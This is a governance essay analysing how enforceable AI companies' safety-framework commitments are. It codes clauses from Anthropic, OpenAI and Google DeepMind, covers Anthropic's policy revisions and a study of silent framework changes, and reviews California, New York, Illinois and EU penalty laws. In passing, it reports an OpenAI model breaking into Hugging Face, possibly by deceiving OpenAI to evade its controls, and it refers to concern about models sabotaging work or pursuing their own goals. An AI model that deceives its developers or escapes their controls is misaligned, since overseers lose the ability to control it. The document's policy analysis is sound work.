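- **Obligation without consequence:** the duty is definite, but nobody outside the company can impose a consequence for a breach.
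- **Enforceable obligation:** someone outside the company can establish a breach and impose a consequence.

In the rows for definitions, the attribute column holds the thing defined and the aim column holds its defining properties. "Internal correction" means a company's general promise to investigate and correct breaches of its framework. The coding covers only what the frameworks themselves provide and excludes legal penalties.

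| Clause | Attribute | Deontic | Aim | Condition | Or else | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: threshold for automated research | The threshold | None | Models that could replace all its research staff at competitive cost, or AI progress that doubles in pace, plausibly because of automation | "if we determine" that this is so | None | Definition |
| Anthropic: delay when in the lead | "We" | "will" | Delay development and deployment as needed to show that catastrophic risk is contained | It has or will soon have a highly capable model, with "clear evidence" that no competitor soon will | Internal correction | Discretionary promise |
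| Anthropic: Risk Reports | "We" | "will" | Publish a Risk Report | Every three to six months | Internal correction | Obligation without consequence |
| OpenAI: High threshold | The threshold | None | Capabilities that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm" | None stated | None | Definition |
| OpenAI: ban on deployment | OpenAI and its staff | Implicit "must not" | Deploy a model | The model has reached the High threshold and OpenAI has not "sufficiently minimized" the risks | Internal correction | Discretionary promise |
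| OpenAI: publication | OpenAI | "will" | Publish information that includes the scope of testing and the reasons for deployment | For each major deployment | Internal correction | Obligation without consequence |
| Google DeepMind: threshold for AI research | The threshold | None | A model that "has been used" to speed up AI development substantially, compared with "historical rates" | None stated | None | Definition |
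| Google DeepMind: approval before release | Unstated, so the company | Implicit | Deploy a model externally | Only after a governance body has found the remaining risk acceptable | None | Obligation without consequence |
| Google DeepMind: warning governments | "We" | "aim to" | Share relevant information with government authorities | A model poses a serious unmitigated risk to the public | None | Aspiration |

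A single coder classified these nine clauses as an illustration. Nine are too few to support percentages, which would require a much larger collection, such as the 710 commitments in Zhu's study.

Anthropic's duty to publish Risk Reports was the easiest to classify. If more than six months pass between reports, anyone can show a breach from the publication dates. Anthropic has more discretion over what the reports cover. It must include an internal model only if it has determined that the model could pose certain risks well above those of models in earlier reports. It also promises a separate analysis of some internal models within 30 days of making such a determination. Outsiders cannot know when the 30 days begin unless Anthropic tells them.

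OpenAI's duty to publish is in the same class, although the lack of a deadline makes a breach harder to show.

Anthropic's promise to delay depends almost entirely on its own judgement. Anthropic decides whether its model is "highly capable", whether the evidence about competitors is clear, and whether the argument for safety is strong enough. The duty ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know whether the promise applies. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations. The promise is still more than an aspiration, because Anthropic would plainly be in breach if it announced that it had such a model and a clear lead, then carried on without making any argument for safety.

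### The hardest decisions

Three of the nine clauses could reasonably have gone into another class.

The first is Anthropic's threshold for automated research. The sentence begins "We will consider this threshold to be met if we determine" and then gives two tests. The table treats it as a definition because it mainly defines what counts as crossing the threshold. Coded word by word, it would be a norm, with Anthropic as the attribute, "will" as the deontic, and "consider" as the aim. But that norm would require very little, since Anthropic would only have to consider the threshold met once it had determined that it was.

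Another coder could call it a discretionary promise because Anthropic makes the determination. The tests are fairly precise, though, which gives outsiders specific grounds for disputing its decision. Under one test, the models must be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Under the other, a year must bring as much progress as two years would have brought at the earlier pace, and the automation of research must plausibly have caused much of the acceleration. In Anthropic's example, if training improvements normally increase effective scale ninefold each year, doubling the pace means an increase of about 81-fold (9 × 9, or two ordinary years' growth).

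Whichever class the coder chooses, the coding needs to record that other duties depend on this threshold. A model that crosses it counts as "highly capable", which is one of the conditions for Anthropic's promise to delay. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold would not be met if AI tools greatly sped up research while the overall pace of progress stayed constant or slowed. It said the threshold was meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and had been difficult to define. The clarification affects when Anthropic must delay, although the promise itself does not mention the pace of progress.

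OpenAI's handling of Astra also shows how much can depend on the company's judgment of whether a model meets a threshold. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said only that the company "cannot rule out" that Astra had such capabilities. OpenAI gathered more evidence and ran more tests before placing Astra at the Critical threshold in September. The definition could therefore have stayed the same while the company's conclusion became firmer.

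The second difficult clause is OpenAI's ban on deploying High-capability models. Its classification depends on how specific a requirement "sufficiently minimized" sets. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published by OpenAI, says the new version contains "stronger requirements" for what the phrase means in practice. A coder who agreed might call the ban an obligation without consequence. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the sections on safeguards generally do not specify how much assurance OpenAI needs, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". A coder who accepted this argument might call the ban an aspiration.

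Calling the ban an aspiration seems too harsh, because some conduct would breach it on any reading. OpenAI could not release a High-capability model with no safeguards and claim to have minimized the risk. In less extreme cases, OpenAI's leadership decides whether the safeguards are sufficient, so the ban is a discretionary promise.

Google DeepMind's clause on approval before release is coded as a firmer duty, although it may protect the public less, since a mistaken approval would not breach it. The company's records would show whether the governance body had reached a decision before the release. Another coder could fairly call this a discretionary promise too, because the company controls the body. The table follows the clause's wording, which requires only that the company obtain a decision first. The classes therefore measure how definite a duty is, so a narrow procedural duty can rank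 above a more ambitious one.

The third is Google DeepMind's statement that it aims to warn governments about serious unmitigated risks. The table lists this as an aspiration because, with "aim to" as the deontic, even complete silence would not clearly breach it. A coder with access to internal records might instead call it a discretionary promise. If the records showed that Google had found such a risk and nobody had considered telling a government, it would be hard to argue that the company ever had that aim. The class can therefore depend on what evidence the coder assumes an investigator would have.

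### The power of Anthropic's trust

None of the nine clauses is an enforceable obligation, but two others in Anthropic's policy come closer. Both concern the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

One clause in Anthropic's policy applies if the company justifies going ahead with a model largely by arguing that other developers' models already pose similar risks. The board and the trust must then both approve the Risk Report, which normally needs approval only from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. This gives the trustees a veto over the report when competition is most likely to tempt the company. The condition is weak because the argument about other developers must play "a major role" in the decision, and the policy does not say who judges that. The managers who write the report could present the argument as a minor consideration.

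The other clause gives management less discretion. If the trust asks for an external review of a Risk Report, Anthropic "will conduct" one, and the trust must approve the choice of reviewers. Because the trustees' request triggers the duty, Anthropic cannot avoid it by reaching a convenient conclusion about its own models, and the trustees would know at once if it refused.

This makes the duty enforceable only if the trust counts as separate from the company. The trustees' financial independence and their power to choose directors are good reasons to think it does. But the trust is part of Anthropic's governance, and the board can change the policy without the trust's agreement. On balance, the clause is better coded as an obligation without consequence. Anthropic could make the clause considerably stronger by requiring the trust's consent before the board could remove it.

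## How companies change their own commitments

A company that writes its own safety framework can normally rewrite it. A duty that the company can change before it applies is weaker than it sounds, and an analyst who codes only one version of the framework will miss this. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the board can still amend the policy without the Long-Term Benefit Trust's agreement. Anthropic promises to publish each new version by the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance warning.

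The formula for keeping a costly promise, C < G + R + pS, compares the cost of a pause only with the losses that follow a breach, so it leaves out the option of amending the promise. A company that amends its promise avoids the breach and incurs only the losses from amending, A, so it will keep the promise only if C is also lower than A. These losses are mostly bad publicity, and there is little of that if nobody notices the change or understands what it does.

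Some amendments come shortly before a duty would apply. Anthropic once promised to define the tests for each level of safeguards by the time it developed models at the level below. According to Anthropic's changelog, it dropped that promise in March 2025 and first activated its third level, ASL-3, in May. Also in May, it narrowed the range of insiders that ASL-3 security had to withstand. Anthropic justified the first change by saying that dangerous capabilities do not emerge in neat levels, and the second by saying that the few employees able to steal a model hardly affect the risks in question. These reasons may be good, but a promise is supposed to restrict a company's later choices, and these two did little to restrict Anthropic's.

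### How much companies reveal about their changes

Zhu's *Silent Revision* study measures how many of these changes a reader could learn about from the company itself. Zhu collected 43 framework versions from twelve companies, along with anything the companies had published to explain their revisions. Seven of the companies had issued more than one version. In twelve pairs of consecutive versions, Zhu looked for the later counterpart of each earlier commitment and then for new commitments, which gave a total of 710 commitment instances.

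A change counts as material if it alters at least one of six things: the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, its actor, the strength of the obligation, how much the company must disclose, or the consequence. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's account would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. Three cases show the possible answers:

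- **Announced:** Meta stated in its changelog that its measure for high-risk models had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations."
- **Partly announced:** Microsoft halved how often it must discuss improvements to its framework, from every six months to every twelve. Its changelog mentions "adjusting the update cadence" without giving the direction.
- **Silent:** OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models. The next version has only a discretionary clause on outside testing, and none of the twelve items in OpenAI's changelog mentions the difference.

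A partly announced change counts as silent under the strict measure but not under the lenient one. If M is the number of material changes, S the number that are silent and P the number that are partly announced, the strict rate is (S + P) / M and the lenient rate is S / M.

| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
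| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 2025 to 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
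| All eight | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

For Anthropic's move from version 2.2 to 3.0, the strict rate is (27 + 31) / 86, or 67 percent, and the lenient rate is 27 / 86, or 31 percent. The other four pairs are from xAI, which published no account of its revisions and so has no rate.

The rates depend on how changes are counted, because a company that describes its changes by theme will leave many individual commitments unmentioned. When Zhu grouped the changes by document section, the rates fell to 49 and 20 percent. Longer explanations did not clearly lower the rates. Anthropic's explanation of version 3.0 was the longest of the eight, at more than 14,000 words. Companies that listed more separate items tended to have lower rates, though eight pairs are too few to establish a pattern.

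Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75 percent) weakened or removed the commitment or moved it to another document. Companies also added 173 commitments. If every addition counted as a strengthening, the share would be 48 percent (230 of 479). That count would be generous, since a new promise to publish a report does not make up for a lost promise to pause. Still, the 75 percent covers only existing commitments, so it does not show whether the frameworks became weaker overall. It also does not show that the companies became less careful. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that a company might simplify its public document while tightening its internal practice, or might correct a badly calibrated commitment.

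Under the strict measure, 70 percent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. The gap nearly disappears under the lenient measure, at 33 and 30 percent. So companies left out weakenings entirely about as often as strengthenings, but were more likely to describe weakenings vaguely. They partly announced 37 percent of weakenings, compared with 22 percent of strengthenings. Zhu compares this with research on organisations that show outsiders a reassuring formal structure while behaving differently, but does not infer intent. People who write changelogs may just be more interested in additions than removals.

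Zhu was the only human who coded the changes, and also wrote the codebook, settled the disputes and held the hypothesis being tested. The other coders were all Claude models, made by Anthropic, one of the companies in the study. On whether a change was announced, partly announced or silent, two of these models had agreement scores with Zhu of only 0.59 and 0.60, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667. Most of the disagreement was about whether a change was announced or only partly announced. After Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from 53 to 30 percent, while the strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 percent. The study also has no comparison group, so it can't show whether banks or drug companies do any better when they revise their own standards.

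### Anthropic's February 2026 revision

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, is the largest revision in the study by number of material changes. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if it could not make its models safe enough. It also divided its safeguards into those it plans to adopt regardless of what other companies do and those it recommends to the whole industry. The table codes two clauses from before the change, quoted from GovAI and Zhu, and two from after it. In all four, the actor is Anthropic and the only "or else" is internal correction.

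| Clause | Deontic | Aim | Condition | What ends the duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old: general promise | "commitment not to" | Train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm | Safeguards do not keep risks "below acceptable levels" | Adequate safeguards |
| Old: pause in training | "will" | Pause training | The model is at least as capable as one that needs ASL-3 security, which is not yet in place | Putting that security in place and establishing that it is sufficient |
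| New: Anthropic in the lead | "will" | Delay development and deployment as needed to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Anthropic has or will imminently have a highly capable model, with "clear evidence" that no competitor soon will | A strong argument, or Anthropic no longer believing it has a significant lead |
| New: careful competitors | "will" | Delay development and deployment as needed to match competitors' reduction of risk | "Strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument for safety | Matching those competitors |

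The deontics are about equally firm, and every row leaves a good deal to Anthropic's own judgement, so a coder who recorded only those two features would see little change. The main difference is in the conditions, which used to concern only Anthropic's model and safeguards and now also concern its competitors. Neither new clause covers the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for the rewrite, a close rival with weak safeguards.

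The old promises were less absolute than they looked because, as GovAI points out, a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent protection. In the first version, Anthropic reserved this exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor close to causing a global catastrophe, but the second version broadened it. Both the old and new policies make Anthropic's restraint depend on its rivals, but they differ when nobody can tell how careful those rivals are. The old duty stayed in force in that case, while the new policy imposes no duty to delay.

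Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that the danger to the public depends on every developer, so if one company stopped while others went on without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. In the post announcing version 3.0, Anthropic adds that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but even a long laboratory trial did not show that the risk was high. It also says that governments had moved slowly and that one company might be unable to build some of the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

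This is a good argument against promising to stop regardless of what others do, but a weaker one for reversing the default, because the footnote already dealt with reckless rivals. GovAI replies that relying on the footnote would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its own model added little risk. That temptation remains in version 3.0, because Anthropic may still justify going ahead partly by comparison with other developers, although it must now report on the comparison.

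GovAI's first reaction was "rather negative" but became more favourable on a closer reading. It still thinks Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because doing so would previously have drawn public scrutiny and a pause would have been a credible warning to others. But it doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and it values the new Risk Reports and the promise to make a significant effort to match any competitor's better safeguard that costs about the same. It also suggests promises that Anthropic could have made on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing its most capable models. These would have placed little burden on Anthropic, so the danger of acting alone doesn't easily explain their absence.

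thezvi is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and asking, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" It is hard to show that Anthropic breached the old policy's text, because the policy allowed for amendments and, by Anthropic's account, the company made the change before its models reached the higher levels. The critics have a better case that Anthropic led people to believe the pause was binding. GovAI agrees that the company gave this impression and failed to correct it.

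Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase refers to Ulysses, who ordered his sailors to tie him up and ignore him if he begged to be released. Anthropic's commitments did not bind the company in this way, because its board could always change them.

### What happened at the threshold

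On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic reported that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to write a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Anthropic was already publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models, which cover some of the same material, but Version 3.0 removed both the threshold and the obligation just as the obligation was becoming likely to apply.

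Anthropic also revised the threshold that replaced it. In February, the threshold was a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". In April, version 3.1 replaced that fixed baseline with the pace of progress Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Anthropic called this a clarification, and it clarified the threshold again in July.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, which reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report with access to the unredacted text, used the company's own figures to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 times, just short of double. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that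 it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. It made this statement days before selling shares to the public, so it is unlikely that the company was rewording the definition only to avoid that result.

But the announcement had limited consequences under the new policy. Anthropic's plans for this threshold include ambitious security research and central logs of all critical AI development. The company says it "cannot commit to following" some recommendations on its own, including protection strong enough to stop states from stealing its models.

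Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls the company's recent steps voluntary and hopes to "formalize" them over time, but maintains that stopping or pausing AI development altogether is "both infeasible and undesirable". In institutional grammar, the pause on releases is only a strategy, so Anthropic could resume releases at any time without amending anything.

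### Four remedies

Anthropic publishes a redline, a copy of the new text that marks every edit, for most of its revisions, but not for version 3.0. Zhu used the next revision, from 3.0 to 3.1, to test how much a redline helps. The redline shows all five material changes, while Anthropic's two written summaries leave two of them unclear or unmentioned, including a change to the comparison that decides when a Risk Report must cover an internal model. However, a redline doesn't show which edits matter or whether they strengthen or weaken the commitments, and it is least useful for a complete rewrite, where it would mark nearly every line.

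Zhu therefore proposes a duty to list each material change and its direction. California already requires companies to justify material changes, but a company can give its reasons for a revision without identifying every commitment that changed. The list for version 3.0 would have had 86 entries. Anthropic instead called the update "a comprehensive rewrite" in the policy's changelog and linked to its post. It has kept better records of its non-binding goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the original wording of a goal on testing safeguards, its target date, and the dates Anthropic completed it and removed it from the roadmap. A company could still describe a weakening as a clarification in the list Zhu proposes, but readers could check each entry against the old and new texts.

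Readers can compare the old and new versions of a commitment only if both remain available. Meta replaced its framework in March 2025 without changing the version number, and the new file no longer covered models that merely matched the most capable ones. Anthropic's separate compliance framework has a changelog covering four versions, but the company has withdrawn the first three. Keeping archived copies with a digital fingerprint, as Zhu did, would solve this at almost no cost.

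Redlines and lists make a change visible, which discourages amending, but only a notice period would delay it. If weakenings took effect only after six months, the old threshold for AI research would have applied to Anthropic's models until late August 2026, and the company would have had to write its case if one of them crossed it. The notice period has to be longer than a company can predict its models' capabilities, or the company can amend as soon as it expects to reach a threshold. Improvements should not have to wait, so someone must decide which changes are weakenings. That is often difficult, since 54 of the 306 changes to existing commitments in Zhu's study both strengthened and weakened them. A long notice period could also keep a company tied to a rule that had turned out to be dangerous, so it would need an exception for emergencies. Anthropic's old footnote shows how such exceptions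 can grow.

The last remedy, outside consent, is the only one that stops a company from changing its commitments on its own. Anthropic's trust is an obvious candidate to give that consent, if it counts as separate enough from the company. In April 2026 Anthropic widened the trustees' powers over Risk Reports, but left them with only a right to be consulted on amendments. Requiring their consent to every change would be unwieldy and could block useful corrections. Anthropic could instead name a few clauses in advance, starting with the duties to delay, and require the trustees' consent to weaken them. The consent requirement would have to be one of those clauses, or the board could delete it first.

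## Laws that attach penalties to company frameworks

A legislature can supply the penalty that a company's commitment lacks without writing any safety standard of its own. California did this in SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The company writes the commitments, one section of the law obliges it to keep them, and another sets a penalty for breaking them. Suppose a company's framework includes the promise "We will test every new model before release". An analyst working from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, could nest that promise like this:

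1. The company will test every new model before release,
2. and a large developer "shall write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework,
3. or else it "shall be subject to a civil penalty" of up to $1 million per violation.

The promise by itself is a norm. The second statement makes breaking it a breach of state law, and the third adds the "or else". Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and the law does not require the attorney general to do so. Still, the statements together link the promise to an official whom the company does not control and who can take money from it.

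The law may also reduce the ambiguity of present-tense statements such as "We conduct a risk assessment". The company must "implement" its framework as well as publish it, so it would be harder for the company to argue that it was only describing its practice. An attorney general would not need to find a "must" or a "will" in the sentence.

### The duties in three state laws

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 repeat much of California's wording. Both take effect on 1 January 2027, although SB 315's framework and audit duties start a year later. All three laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The table shows the main duties, coded from the California text, the bill published by the New York State Senate (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's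 *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| Actor | Deontic | Action | Trigger | Deadline | Penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer | shall | Write, implement, comply with and publish a framework | None, so always (Illinois: from 2028) | None stated | Yes |
| Large developer | shall | Publish the changed framework and a justification | A material modification | 30 days | Yes |
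| Any frontier developer | shall | Publish a report on the model | Deploying a new or substantially modified model | By the time of deployment | Large developers only |
| Any frontier developer | shall | Report a critical safety incident to the state | Discovering it (California), or having enough facts to believe it occurred (New York, Illinois) | 15 days in California, 72 hours in the others | Large developers only |
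| Any frontier developer | shall not | Make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | None, so always | None | Large developers only |
| Large developer, Illinois only | shall | Retain an independent auditor | None, from 2028 | Every year | Yes |

A coder has to read the penalty clause closely, because it may not cover every developer or duty in the law (last column). A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue must report incidents, but the penalty clauses in all three laws name only large developers. The reporting duty is therefore a norm for the smaller developer and a rule for a large one. The clauses also leave out the duty to review the framework once a year. A large developer that skipped the review would risk a penalty only if its framework also promised the review, as Google DeepMind's does.

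The laws differ in how much control a developer has over when it must report. California's 15-day deadline for reporting an incident runs from when the developer discovers it. In New York and Illinois, the 72-hour deadline can start once the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, so it cannot gain time by putting off a conclusion. Large developers must also send the state a summary of the risks from internal use of their models every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In California the developer chooses the alternative schedule, but in New York a state office must agree to it.

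All three laws define a "critical safety incident" narrowly. The theft of a model's weights or the loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or injury. The OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face would probably not count unless the model had also deceived OpenAI to get around the company's controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This resembles a licence, but the statement covers the company's identity, owners and contacts, not the safety of its models. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. Illinois has a similar requirement.

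### Breaking a framework, hiding it and lying about it

Suppose the company that promised to test every model releases one untested. A law that punishes only failure to publish a framework would not penalize the company, because its framework is on its website. A law against false statements might apply if the company claimed to have run the tests. If it openly admits skipping them, only a law that punishes breach of the framework clearly applies.

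The three state laws penalize all three kinds of conduct. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, attaches fines to duties in the Act itself.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of own framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not in itself |
| Failure to publish a framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 | Not in itself |
| False statements | Yes | Yes | Yes | In answers to the regulator |
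| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Who can seek or impose it | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |

The state laws excuse a false statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. They have no such exception for breaking a framework. A company that sincerely misread its own wording, as OpenAI might say it did over its misalignment safeguards, could therefore avoid the penalty for a false statement but still face the one for breaking its framework.

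These laws would change the coding of only some of the nine clauses from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic's duty to publish Risk Reports would become an enforceable obligation if it appeared in the framework that the law covers. The same is true of OpenAI's duty to publish information about major deployments and Google DeepMind's duty to get approval before a release. OpenAI's promise not to deploy until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk would be harder to enforce, since the attorney general would have to persuade a court that OpenAI's leadership had judged wrongly. Google DeepMind's aim to warn governments would remain an aspiration.

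The state penalties are also small. Gallagher notes that Anthropic was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year in revenue by early 2026. At that rate the company would take in $1 million in less than half an hour. In the formula for keeping a costly promise, C < G + R + pS, the punishment S would almost never outweigh the cost of a long pause. A lawsuit might deter a company more through R, the damage to its reputation. California's law does not define how to count violations, so a company that broke several clauses might owe several penalties. New York's legislators first set maximums of $10 million and $30 million, then cut them to bring the law closer to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

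### The European Union's direct duties

The AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce those models' systemic risks, whatever the companies have written in a framework. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out one way to meet the Act's requirements. Its signatories commit to having and following a safety framework.

*The AI Act's GPAI Code*, an article written while the Code was still a draft, explains how the Act's fines relate to company frameworks. The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently infringes the Act, disregards the Commission's measures, or refuses to hand over information or give access to a model. Breaking a framework is not one of these grounds, but it weakens a company's defence, because a signatory can rely on the Code to show that it complies with the Act once the EU has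 judged the Code adequate, and the Commission takes Code commitments into account when it sets a fine.

According to the article, signing also has a drawback because it gives the regulator something specific to check, so a company that signs may draw more scrutiny than one that does not. A company that declines to sign must still show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements.

The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes the AI Office, part of the Commission, as the only body that can enforce the Act's provisions on general-purpose models. Its main enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. They include demanding documents, obtaining access to models for evaluation, and requiring a provider to correct a problem or reduce a risk (the law firm Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). An order to reduce a risk can change what a company does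 with a model, whereas the penalty clauses in the American laws only let a court make the company pay after a violation.

An amendment that took effect days earlier, on 27 July according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026), left these powers in place. It postponed the main requirements for high-risk AI systems but kept the original timetable for the provisions on general-purpose models, as the National Law Review reports. It also gave the AI Office exclusive oversight of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

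The potential fines are much larger than in the United States. For a company with $20 billion in annual turnover, 3 percent is $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for a single violation. The percentage exceeds the fixed €15 million once turnover passes €500 million, so it would set the limit for nearly every company that counts as large under the American laws.

It is less certain whether the office can use its powers well. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, which found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

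### Who would discover a breach

Ostrom's test for an "or else" requires somebody to watch for violations, and California's law is weak on this point. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and that enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and risk summaries, but the law does not empower it to inspect a company's records or test its models. The penalty for breaking a framework is therefore a doubtful "or else" by Ostrom's standard, though Frantz and Siddiki's codebook would count it as one.

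Whistleblowers fill part of the gap. Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents may tell the attorney general that their company has broken the law, which includes breaking its own framework. The company may not retaliate or use a contract to stop them. If an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to a punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the disclosure. These provisions outlaw agreements like those OpenAI once used against former staff, at least where they would stop a covered employee from making a protected report. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of these laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that New York's act has no whistleblower protections.

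Illinois goes further by requiring an audit. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the law's framework section, including the duty to follow its own framework. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. The auditor is entitled to see unredacted documents and must describe any material deviation. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

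The law does not penalize a company for a bad audit, but the audit gives the attorney general evidence of a breach, which is punishable. The White House accord of September 2026 provides no such evidence to enforcers because its auditors report only within the company. CSIS reports that the audit requirement was hard to pass elsewhere. California's legislators added a requirement for an outside evaluator to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it, and New York's dropped a similar duty after fierce opposition.

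*Trust but Verify*, Carnegie's November report on implementing SB 53 (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), takes a more favourable view of California's approach. It argues that policymakers risk entrenching bad rules if they act early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 eases this dilemma by letting companies design their own risk management while requiring them to disclose evidence that can inform later laws. On this view, the law can succeed even if the state never collects a penalty, provided officials learn enough from the disclosures.

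The report also recommends that California strengthen the system for evaluating models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that the law empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims. That seems to overstate what SB 53 does, since it gives officials documents to read but few means of checking them. The recommendation to strengthen evaluation fits the critics' account better.

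### What has been enforced

By early December 2026, only California and the European Union had penalties of this kind in force, and the EU had been able to impose fines for only four months. Gallagher's account of the disputes over OpenAI's and Google's releases in February 2026, when SB 53 already applied, mentions no penalty under it. xAI released the model that exceeded its limit on dishonesty in August 2025, before the law took effect. Carnegie's report, published ten months after that, still refers to choices made "at the beginning of implementation".

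The federal government may override state AI laws before they are fully tested. CSIS describes a December 2025 executive order that set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, and March 2026 White House recommendations that urged Congress to override them. Gallagher points out that the recommendations proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks. If Congress followed them and added nothing, a company's promise would again be a norm, backed only by general law.

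### Promises to consumers and investors

General law covers some broken promises even in states with no AI-specific law. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices in commerce. A statement can be deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The commission has long enforced this ban against companies that broke their own privacy policies, which, like AI safety frameworks, are promises a company writes for itself.

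The commission usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. It obtains an order against the company and can seek penalties if the company breaks the order. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had broken such an order. The penalty can therefore be far larger than California's maximum, but only for a second violation.

This law applies less easily to safety frameworks than to privacy policies. Customers plainly care whether a chatbot keeps their messages private. It is harder to show that they chose it because its developer promised to withhold models that could help build a weapon, although a hospital or bank might care a good deal about security. In 2026 the commission sent legal demands to AI companies. Such demands can produce the internal records an outsider needs to test a promise that depends on the company's own judgement, but they do not establish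 that anyone broke the law.

Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, so investors can now also sue the company over false or misleading statements that matter to the value of its shares. Anthropic stated in its listing documents that it had met its threshold for automated research, which put an important safety judgement in a document with legal consequences. Investors can bring these claims themselves, whereas only the attorney general can sue over a broken framework under the three state laws.

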